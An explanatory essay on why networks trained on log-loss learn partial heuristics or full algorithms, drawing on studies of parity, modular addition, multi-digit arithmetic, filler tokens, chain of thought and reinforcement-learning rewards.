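Partial clues turn up in sums, board games and medical questions, so training on log-loss may produce them in general. The argument for this has three premises. First, a partial clue lowers the loss on its own, even when the model gives it very little weight. Second, gradient descent, the procedure that trains these networks, changes each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss at that moment. Third, a full method often has parts that lower the loss only when all of them are in place. The model should therefore learn partial clues first, and it may never learn the full method.

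But if the input determines the answer, average log-loss is lowest when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on every input that occurs, which takes a full solution. So if a model keeps relying on partial clues, the cause must be something other than log-loss. Gradient descent may fail to find the minimum, the data may rarely include inputs on which the clues fail, or the network may have too few parameters or layers for the full method.

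### Parts that pay only together

Suppose a mechanism has k parts, and it adds the product of their strengths to the logit of the correct answer. If one part is missing, the mechanism adds nothing. The gain from strengthening one part is proportional to the product of the others, so parts that are all weak grow slowly. If they all start at the same strength u, and a higher logit lowers the loss at a constant rate g, then

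du/dt = g u^(k−1)

From a starting strength of 0.001, the time until u reaches 1 is:

| Parts | Time, in units of 1/g |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 999 |
| 4 | 500,000 |

These times depend heavily on the starting strength. If four parts each start at 0.1, the time is only about 50. The rate g also shrinks as the model approaches the right answer. But the calculation shows why a clue that needs one new part can appear long before a method that needs four, even if the method would eventually reduce the loss more.

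Networks can slowly learn a full method even when partial clues don't improve their guesses. In the hidden-parity task of Barak and colleagues, k bits in a string of n determine the answer, and a guess that uses only some of them is no better than chance. They tried 15 network configurations on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two to four relevant bits. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, so each additional relevant bit made the task much slower to learn.

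Barak and colleagues found that the gradient already differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and that training gradually amplifies this difference while the loss barely changes. In an idealised network that they analysed mathematically, the error rate stays at 49% or more for almost all of training. None of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, as a few should have if the networks were finding the right bits by chance. The starting weights also affected the learning time far more than the particular training examples did.

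The second premise needs a qualification, because gradient descent can follow a signal too faint to show up in the loss. A model can still learn a task that offers no useful partial clues, but the time required rises steeply with the number of parts that have to work together.

### One ring or two

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which tasks are too hard to learn this way. In one of their tasks, lines join eight points into either one ring of eight or two rings of four. The model reads the list of lines in random order and must say whether a path connects two given points. Any three lines look the same in both cases, so a clue based on fewer than four lines doesn't help the model answer. With 2n points, the model has to combine at least n lines.

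Abbe and colleagues call this number the globality degree. It is the size of the smallest set S of input tokens for which

I(X_S, counts; Y) ≥ 1/n^c

for some constant c. Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, Y is the answer, X_S is the tokens in S, and the counts record how often each token occurs in the whole input. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality degree stays fixed as the input gets longer. This fits the parity results, where k stayed small. They prove that learning fails for one variant of the ring task, under technical assumptions about the network and its training.

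In these experiments, a transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps when each small ring had seven or more points. For models with 25 and 85 million parameters, the amount of training needed also rose steeply as the rings grew.

The same question was much easier on random graphs with 24 points and 24 lines, where a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Abbe and colleagues give evidence that it used shortcuts, such as counting how many lines meet at a point. Well-connected points are more likely to have a path between them. Whether a network learned partial clues thus depended on whether the data contained any. The comparison doesn't show that shortcuts kept the network from learning to trace paths, because it also couldn't trace long paths when the data had no shortcuts.

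### Pythia's arithmetic over the course of training

Ordinary arithmetic offers many partial clues, and Nikankin and colleagues examined how a language model accumulates them. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers have published copies saved during training. The researchers compared the last copy, from step 143,000, with earlier ones at 10,000-step intervals back to step 23,000, the earliest that was already good at arithmetic.

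They first looked for the final model's heuristic neurons in the earlier copies, counting a neuron as present if it already had the same label. The share present rose gradually. In each copy, the neurons that kept their role until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of what all its heuristic neurons contributed to performance. The other 21% came from heuristics that later lost their importance.

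The researchers repeated their second knockout experiment on each copy to check whether the heuristics had replaced a different method. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fitted the prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it much less. If the model had earlier used a method that didn't depend on these neurons, it should still have got some answers right.

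These results suggest that Pythia relied on heuristics for arithmetic from step 23,000 onwards. But by that step, 16% of the way through training, it had already learned the arithmetic it could do, so the order in which it learned clues, stored answers or anything else is unknown. The knockout test also has the same weakness as in Llama, because the neurons with matching labels are mostly the active ones.

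Pythia is also poorly suited to finding a full method, because even the final model got most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong. Its copies show how a bag of heuristics grows but can't show whether a better method eventually replaces it. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may get stuck with simple strategies they learn early, and leave open whether regularisation, which discourages needlessly complex solutions, would help.

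### Multiplication that stops at the middle digits

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) recorded a network getting stuck in this way. They trained a small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, to multiply four-digit numbers. It wrote the answer from right to left so that it could handle carries in the usual order. The training set had 80,800 products, about 0.1% of the possible ones.

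The network got about 81% of the digits right, an average of 1.5 wrong out of eight, but under 1% of whole answers. It learned the first digit and the last two almost immediately, and the third from the right later. It never mastered the four in between, but it must have narrowed them down, since random guessing would get an average of 3.6 of those four wrong. Longer training made no difference, and a network with 12 layers got stuck at the same point.

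The middle digits are hard because they depend on so many products. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on. Digit k of the answer comes from the running value

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁, summed over all i + j = k

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The digit to write is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 38 = 1,786, the units give 7 × 8 = 56, so the network should write 6 and carry 5. The tens give 4 × 8 + 7 × 3 + 5 = 58, so it should write 8 and carry 5 again. With four-digit factors, the fourth digit from the right needs four new products and a carry that depends on six earlier ones.

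Bai and colleagues found two ways to get the network past this point. One was to include the written intermediate steps in the training examples and then delete a few more of them in each round, until only the question and answer remained. A network of the same size then got 100% of the test products right without writing any steps. The other was to add a second penalty during training for representing ĉₖ incorrectly at each digit, which raised accuracy to 99%. This network still learned the outer digits first, but then worked inwards to the middle.

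Two layers are therefore enough for this task, and the original failure didn't come from a lack of size or depth. Both remedies rewarded intermediate results before those results could improve the final answer, which is consistent with the third premise. But they also gave the network extra information, so a much larger training set of plain products might also have worked. Bai and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% accuracy.

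They blame the failure on the distance between the digits that have to be combined. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that this distance comes from writing the numbers in a single row. If the partial products are laid out on a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Both accounts can be right about the setups tested, because the distance isn't inherent to multiplication but does exist for a language model, which reads digits in a row.

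The network that learned to multiply still represents digits through partial properties. Its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieves the results used to compute each answer digit. In the final layer, the representations of the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. One axis separates even digits from odd ones, and the position around the pentagon gives the remainder after division by 5. Parity and that remainder together determine the digit, so here the two clues are part of a method that works on every product tested.

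### Exact answers after a long delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks that reach exact answers without such help. The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on the same 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, over and over, and tested it on the rest.

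The network quickly got all the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By then the network was adding by rotation. Its logits were approximately a weighted sum of five waves, which repeat 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times over the 113 candidates. Each wave is only a partial clue, because it doesn't clearly separate the answer from every other candidate. In the wave that repeats 14 times, a candidate that is off by 8 gets 0.998 of the maximum. Together, the five waves form a full method. With equal weights, the correct answer leads that candidate by 3.6 times the maximum of a single wave. Removing any of the five made the network noticeably worse, and removing everything else from the logits made it slightly better.

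The new method didn't appear as suddenly as the test accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five waves, and how much worse it would do on its training pairs without them. They distinguish three phases:

1. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five waves.
2. From pass 1,400 to 9,400, it built up the rotation method, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low.
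3. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its performance on unseen pairs improved sharply.

In this case, training first led the network to store answers rather than use partial clues. Training also kept changing the network after the log-loss on the training pairs was close to zero, when a better method could barely reduce it further.

The remaining pressure came from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that training adds to the log-loss. The networks didn't grok without this or some other form of regularisation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total as

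total loss = log-loss + (α/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Confident answers need large logits, which usually need large weights. If a general method gets the same logits from smaller weights than a store of memorised answers, training can lower the total by shifting from one to the other. Varma and colleagues call such a method more efficient. A store also becomes less efficient with every training pair it has to hold, while a general method stays the same.

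This explanation led to predictions that nobody had tested, including that memorising should be more efficient than the general method below a critical training set size. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already learned the general method and continued training it on fewer pairs. Below a certain number of pairs, its accuracy on the others collapsed, and that number did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on sets close to the critical size. At least six ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, including one at 83%.

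These results strongly support a theory of why memorised answers give way to a general method, but they are weaker evidence on whether heuristics would too. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation assumes nothing lies between memorisation and the general method, whereas realistic tasks involve many mechanisms that each help a little. They add that efficiency is harder to define for mechanisms that don't get every training example right. Grokking can also happen without weight decay, though more slowly, so they think some other effect must push training in the same direction.

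Even on this task, networks don't all learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes which waves a network uses to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of the network have an early advantage because they happen to start with favorable weights.

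### Carries that pass through every column

Addition modulo 113 has no digits or carries, so it leaves out the hardest part of ordinary addition. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the ten billion possible five-digit additions. It learned to add each pair of digits and to use a carry from the column to the right. It could also solve 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through a column that adds up to 9, but it was unreliable on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1,000, where the carry passes through two such columns.

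Quirke and Barez expected the model to learn the parts of addition in an order set by how common each part is, how much it reduces the loss, and which other parts it needs. They estimated that adding digit pairs would cut the loss by half, while passing a carry through a 9 would cut it by only 5%. During training, the loss on sums without carries did fall before the loss on sums with simple carries, and the model never became reliable on long chains of carries.

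Long carry chains contribute very little to the average loss. With random digits, only about one five-digit addition in 22,000 has a carry that starts in the units and passes through all four other columns. A loss of 10 nats on the first digit of those sums would add less than 0.0005 nats to the network's average loss on that digit.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, removed both obstacles. They gave the network a second layer and added extra examples of rare carries to its training data. It then made at most one error in a million sums. They also traced its method, which sorts each column into three cases:

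- digits that add up to 8 or less never produce a carry
- digits that add up to 9 produce one only if they receive one
- digits that add up to 10 or more always produce one

The network then uses the columns further right to settle the second case. For 44,444 + 55,556 = 100,000, the units add up to 10 and the other four columns each add up to 9, so all four pass the carry on and the first digit is 1. Baeumel and colleagues' lookahead rule for language models also leaves the carry undecided when the next column adds up to 9, but it then guesses, while the verified network keeps checking columns until only one value remains.

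Seven such models, for numbers of five, six or ten digits, all used this method. Quirke and colleagues call the circuits verified because they traced each step to particular components and confirmed its role by ablation. It is still a hypothesis that the MLP layers combine the columns by looking up stored combinations. The method covers every case, which is stronger evidence of a full solution than accuracy alone, since a model that made one error per million additions would still get 10,000 of all five-digit additions wrong.

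### Why some networks finish and others don't

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Task | Training data | Other tasks in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 30% of all pairs, repeated | none | nearly 100% of unseen pairs |
| Five-digit addition, one layer | 1.8 million sums | none | about 99% |
| Five-digit addition, two layers | about 1.9 million sums, with extra rare carries | none | at least 99.9999% |
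| Four-digit multiplication, two layers | 80,800 products, repeated | none | under 1% |
| Addition in Pythia-6.9B | general text | all of language modelling | 30% |

Training on a single task helps, because all the network's weights and every training step are used for that task. But the multiplication network also had only one task and got stuck, so a single task isn't enough to guarantee that training finds a full method.

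The two addition networks saw almost the same number of sums, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between them. The second network had an extra layer and saw more examples of the hard cases. Depth clearly mattered, because Quirke and colleagues found that very high accuracy required at least two layers. It is less clear how much the extra examples helped, because both changes were made together. General text probably contains few long chains of carries, so training on it does little to teach a model to handle them.

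Weight decay matters most when a network sees the same examples many times, because the network can then reduce the log-loss to almost nothing by memorising them. If nearly every example is new, stored answers are of little use for the next one, and the log-loss alone favours a general method. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on more of the possible pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs no longer lagged behind accuracy on the training pairs. Unlike memorised answers, heuristics also work on new examples, so fresh data removes them only if it includes enough cases in which they fail.

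The order also depends on what the training text contains. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a model with 86 million parameters on sums with their steps written out in Indonesian. They report that it learned the step-by-step procedure first and only later learned to recall intermediate results directly. When the steps are written out, each part of the procedure immediately helps the model predict the next step, even if it hasn't learned the other parts yet.

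### Shared parameters and rare skills

A language model has to learn thousands of other skills with the same weights it uses for addition. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that such models learn discrete skills, starting with those needed most often. Varma and colleagues describe this as an explanation of why the loss falls so regularly as models grow, with larger models learning more of the skills.

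The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the n-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/n^(1+α), and that every skill saves the same amount of loss whenever it applies. After a model has learned the N most common ones, the remaining loss is proportional to

Σ 1/n^(1+α), summed over n > N, which is approximately 1/(αN^α)

With α = 1, learning twice as many skills halves the remaining loss. The total loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill all at once. The order in which the one-layer addition network learned its parts is consistent with this account, although the network also had to learn some parts before it could learn others.

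The hypothesis predicts that larger models will become competent in rarer and rarer cases, but not whether they will do so with more heuristics or with a full method, since either could count as a skill. Existing heuristics also leave less loss for a full method to remove. If a model already gives the correct sum a probability of 97%, a perfect method would lower the loss by only 0.03 nats per sum, and it would compete with every other skill that could lower the loss as much.

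Sharing parameters could instead favor a full method. A mechanism that adds numbers in calendars, timetables and citations reduces loss in all of them, and the model has to learn it only once. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has addition neurons that it also uses for months and hours. Quirke and colleagues placed a trained addition network inside a larger one and trained the result mostly on subtraction. The combined network reused many of the addition circuits for both operations. When they kept resetting the inserted weights to their original values, accuracy fell, so the circuits had to adapt to their new use.

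How model size affects sharing depends on why models share. If they share because their capacity is limited, a larger model has more room for separate rules and less need for a common method. If they share because weight decay penalizes one shared mechanism less than many separate ones, the pressure to share remains at any size. A larger model also handles more tasks that involve addition, which makes a general adder more useful.

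The saved copies of Pythia could help distinguish these possibilities. If a shared adder develops during training, accuracy on sums, months and hours should begin to rise at about the same time, and the same neurons should become important for all three. If the model learns rules in order of frequency, accuracy on each task should improve separately, starting with the most common cases.

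## Predicting answers that people worked out at length

People often write down a result without the work that produced it. A value in a scientific paper may have taken a month to calculate, but a language model has to predict it with the same number of layers that it uses to predict the word "the".

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting such text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Someone can write the line "2,021, 43, 47" by picking 43 and 47 and multiplying them, but a model has to factor 2,021 to predict the 43. When the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still produce the line in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the primes from their product.

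Yudkowsky finds the same asymmetry in ordinary text. Researchers write a paper's results section by reporting what they observed, while a model has to predict those results. An essay may have taken days to write, but the model gets one pass per token. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because the model has to identify which mistake a particular writer will make.

He was answering the specific claim that a model trained on human text has no reason to learn anything people can't do. His argument works against that claim, because log-loss keeps falling as predictions improve, even past the human level. Some people expected much more. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) describes the hope that a model given the words "The solution to alignment is:" would continue with a good solution.

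### Settling for a plausible range

A model that can't factor 2,021 can still do fairly well at predicting a line that gives its prime factors. If the smaller prime comes first, it can't be above 44, which leaves 14 primes. The digits of 2,021 rule out 2, 3 and 5. Spreading the probability evenly over the other 11 gives a loss of 3.5 bits, and the model can then predict the next token without having found the factor itself.

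In one reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter argues that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would reward. For example, people would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but we don't learn much about people from that. Another commenter, in the LessWrong discussion, sees no reason to think that networks of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, will ever come close to perfect prediction.

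It matters whether the text before the result determines it. The average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(Y | X) + average of D(p ‖ q)

The first part, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty about the result Y that remains for an ideal predictor who has read the preceding text X. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the ideal ones p. For the factors of 2,021, the first part is zero, so a better method could remove the whole 3.5-bit loss. For a measurement from a new experiment, the first part may be large, and the model should then spread its probability across possible results. Yudkowsky imagines an ideal mind hedging in this way when it gives 20% to the next nonsense word that someone makes up, which is a loss of 2.3 bits.

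Now take a result that the text does determine but that has 1,000 equally plausible values for a model with no clue. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is of this kind:

| What the model can do | Probability of the right value | Loss on that token | Contribution to the average loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1% | 9.97 bits | 0.00100 bits |
| narrow the values to 10 | 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.00033 bits |
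| solve it | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A model gets two thirds of the available improvement by narrowing the values to ten. Solving the problem provides the last third, which lowers the average loss by only 0.00033 bits. Raising the probability of every correct token in the corpus by a factor of 1.00023, for example from 20% to 20.005%, would lower the loss by the same amount.

A small average doesn't mean that training never reaches the solution. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain a billion such results, and each one changes the weights a little. When the model gives the right value 10%, the gradient raises that value's logit in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, almost as strongly as if the model had no clue. But if the model can't tell the ten cases apart, each candidate is right one time in ten and wrong the other nine, and the changes cancel:

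0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0

The model therefore keeps hedging until it starts to compute something that separates the cases, and training is slow to develop that computation if its parts help only when combined.

The two positions mostly address different questions. Yudkowsky describes what would lower the loss, while the reply describes what a given network will do to lower it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise distinguishes a network's training goal from the mechanism inside it, and compares language models with brains, which on one theory also organise themselves by predicting what comes next. This leaves open what models can work out in the time they have.

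### What models can answer at once

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models without letting them write any steps. The problems included products of two four-digit numbers and expressions with five to seven nested operations, with 1,000 problems of each kind. Each prompt included ten solved examples.

They also tried filler tokens, which are tokens that say nothing about the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 in order. Placed between the question and the answer, they give the network extra positions at which to compute. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

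| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Four-digit products | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

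The researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves in the models marked with an asterisk, so those scores may come from a skewed selection of attempts. They include the table's largest gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5's scores. Outsiders also have to trust that switching off a closed model's reasoning stops it from writing hidden steps. The setup affects scores even for open models. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on products through an online service but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

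Still, several of these models can multiply four-digit numbers without written working. The two-layer network of Bai and colleagues got under 1% of the answers right on the same task. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the models probably aren't looking up answers in a stored table. But skill at multiplication doesn't carry over to nested expressions, where each operation needs the result of an earlier one. Qwen3.5-397B almost never gets a product wrong, yet it gets fewer than one in five nested expressions right.

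*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler tokens. The benefit appeared with larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt found recent Claude and Gemini models benefit without special training. On questions that chain three facts together, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

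Brauer and colleagues then looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). The logit lens showed the first number at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In another task, where the model had to solve a short chain of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

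To test whether the models use the information at the filler positions, the researchers replaced the stored attention data there with data from a problem that had a different intermediate value. In the equation task, the other problem's answer typically rose from about 236th to 15th place among the candidates. The model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases, so the filler positions influence the result but don't fully control it.

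This explanation doesn't cover every case. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler in Qwen3-235B from attending to the question, it still improved multiplication in one setting. The filler can't have held any work on the problem in that setting, but it may have helped by changing where the model's attention goes.

### Two ways to be right 40% of the time

If researchers sample one answer per problem, a model that solves 40% of the problems and has no chance on the rest gets the same score as one that narrows each problem to a few candidate answers and gives the right one a 40% probability.

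They come apart when each model gets eight attempts. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

for a problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p. The model that narrows every problem reaches 98.3%, while the one that solves some problems and fails completely on the others stays at 40%.

Scoring a model on its most likely answer instead of a random one is misleading in a different way, because it hides the model's uncertainty. If a model assigns 40% probability to the right answer and 30% to each of two wrong ones on every problem, it scores 100%, even though it has only narrowed each problem to three candidates and its loss is still 1.3 bits. Even a perfect score on 1,000 random multiplication problems is consistent with an error rate of 0.3%.

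Wrong answers also differ in how far the model got. In the tungsten and carbon task, Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, its filler positions usually held both numbers but not the sum. An accuracy score counts this the same as having neither number. To distinguish narrowing from solving, researchers need the candidates' probabilities, repeated samples, or a look at the model's computation.

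### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones. For 47 × 38, a model can write 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 8 = 376, then 1,410 + 376 = 1,786. If s stands for the steps and y for the answer, the probability of producing both is

P(s, y | x) = P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · P(y | x, s)

and each factor can be close to 1 even if P(y | x), the probability of the answer without any steps, is small.

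Filler tokens give the model more positions, but information still moves only upward through the layers, so a calculation can't have more dependent steps than the layers allow. Written steps get around this limit because each written result goes back in at the first layer. Brauer and colleagues saw a corresponding difference in DeepSeek V3. The intermediate values of the equations formed in the same order of layers with filler as without it, but when the model wrote out its steps, each value formed just before the model wrote it.

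Written steps help mostly when there is something to calculate. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, an analysis of more than 100 papers on earlier models, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, written steps made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

Long chains of reasoning are vulnerable to error because one early mistake can spoil the rest. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, all 20 are right only 82% of the time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post attributes a stronger version of this objection to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which is that after its first mistake, a model is continuing a text unlike those it learned from, so further mistakes become more likely. However, the calculation assumes that the model never corrects a step, and a model can check the steps it has written.

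In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) prove how much a small written memory can do in an artificial language. A hidden token at the top of a tree passes its value, with random changes, to d tokens below it, and each of those does the same, for h levels. The text consists only of the n = dʰ tokens at the bottom. The hidden tokens are like the topics of a document, its chapters and its paragraphs.

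A model that has no memory and can use only the most recent part of the text has to infer the hidden tokens from that part. Each new piece fits the previous one, but the text as a whole becomes less coherent. In one version of the language, every token is +1 or −1, and each child token is copied from its parent with probability ρ and chosen at random otherwise. The variance of the sum of all the tokens measures how strongly the text leans toward +1 or −1. This variance shrinks by a factor of about dρ² for each level of the tree that doesn't fit into the model's context. The context has to grow in proportion to n for the model's output to come close to the true language.

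The model needs only about log n bits of memory to reproduce the language exactly. It records its current position and the hidden values on the path from the top of the tree to that position. Given these, the rest of the earlier text doesn't affect the next token. For a text of 3⁸ = 6,561 tokens, the model stores 8 hidden values of one bit each and about 13 bits for the position. Once it has chosen a hidden value and written it down, it no longer has to spread its probability over the possible values.

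Small transformers behaved as the theorems predict. In another version of the language, each token takes one of three colours, always different from its parent's. Models with a short context and no memory almost never produced a 4,096-token text that a valid tree could have generated, while models trained on text with the memory states written in almost always did.

The theorem covers only part of what a chain of thought does for arithmetic. Gaitonde and colleagues describe the benefit as statistical rather than computational, because the model without a memory fails when it lacks information about the earlier text. A model that fails to multiply 592 by 392 can see both numbers but has too few steps to work out the product. Gaitonde and colleagues cite earlier work that is closer to this case, on learning parities from noisy data. Adding short worked steps to the training text makes these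 parities learnable, while the problem without them is thought to be too hard for any practical method.

### Rewards for correct answers

Developers now train many models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For this reason, one reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's post in 2024 considered the debate about pure text prediction academic.

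If the model gives one answer per problem and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is p, the probability of the right answer. In the example with 1,000 possible values, narrowing them to ten raises the expected reward from 0.001 to 0.1. Narrowing the ten to one raises it from 0.1 to 1, so this last step brings 90% of the reward, compared with a third of the improvement in log-loss. Every attempt also ends in such a result, whereas a corpus may contain one in 10,000 tokens.

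Reinforcement learning also depends on earlier narrowing. The slopes with respect to the logit z of the right answer are

d(ln p)/dz = 1 − p for log-loss

dp/dz = p(1 − p) for the reward

When the model has no clue, the reward's slope is only 0.001, because the model hardly ever produces a right answer for training to reinforce. When it has ten candidates left, the slope is 0.09, 90 times as steep. A hedge learned from text can therefore make the reward usable.

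But the reward doesn't distinguish a solution from a lucky guess. Suppose a model can narrow a problem to three candidates, which are right 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 if it draws answers in those proportions, and 0.40 if it always gives the first candidate. The reward therefore favours a firm guess even when the model has learned nothing new about the problem. Under log-loss, the same certainty would give an infinite loss whenever the guess was wrong. This may partly explain Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that models trained beyond text prediction were not reliably calibrated.

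Writing out steps gives the model a better way to earn the reward. The model doesn't have to match anyone's text, so training can reinforce any working that leads to the right answer. In a 20-step solution, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the expected reward from 0.82 to 0.98.

Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on products and nested arithmetic, letting it write filler but no working. The chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts rose, but the chance of a right answer on a single attempt hardly rose. The model had apparently learned to vary its answers more usefully without getting much better at settling on the right one. The training rule rescales rewards within groups of attempts, so the result is only a loose test of the simple calculation above.

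They speculate that the filler lets the model consider several candidate answers within one forward pass, but they have no direct evidence that the network represents those candidates at the same time. One way to test this would be to sample many answers from the same stored filler states.
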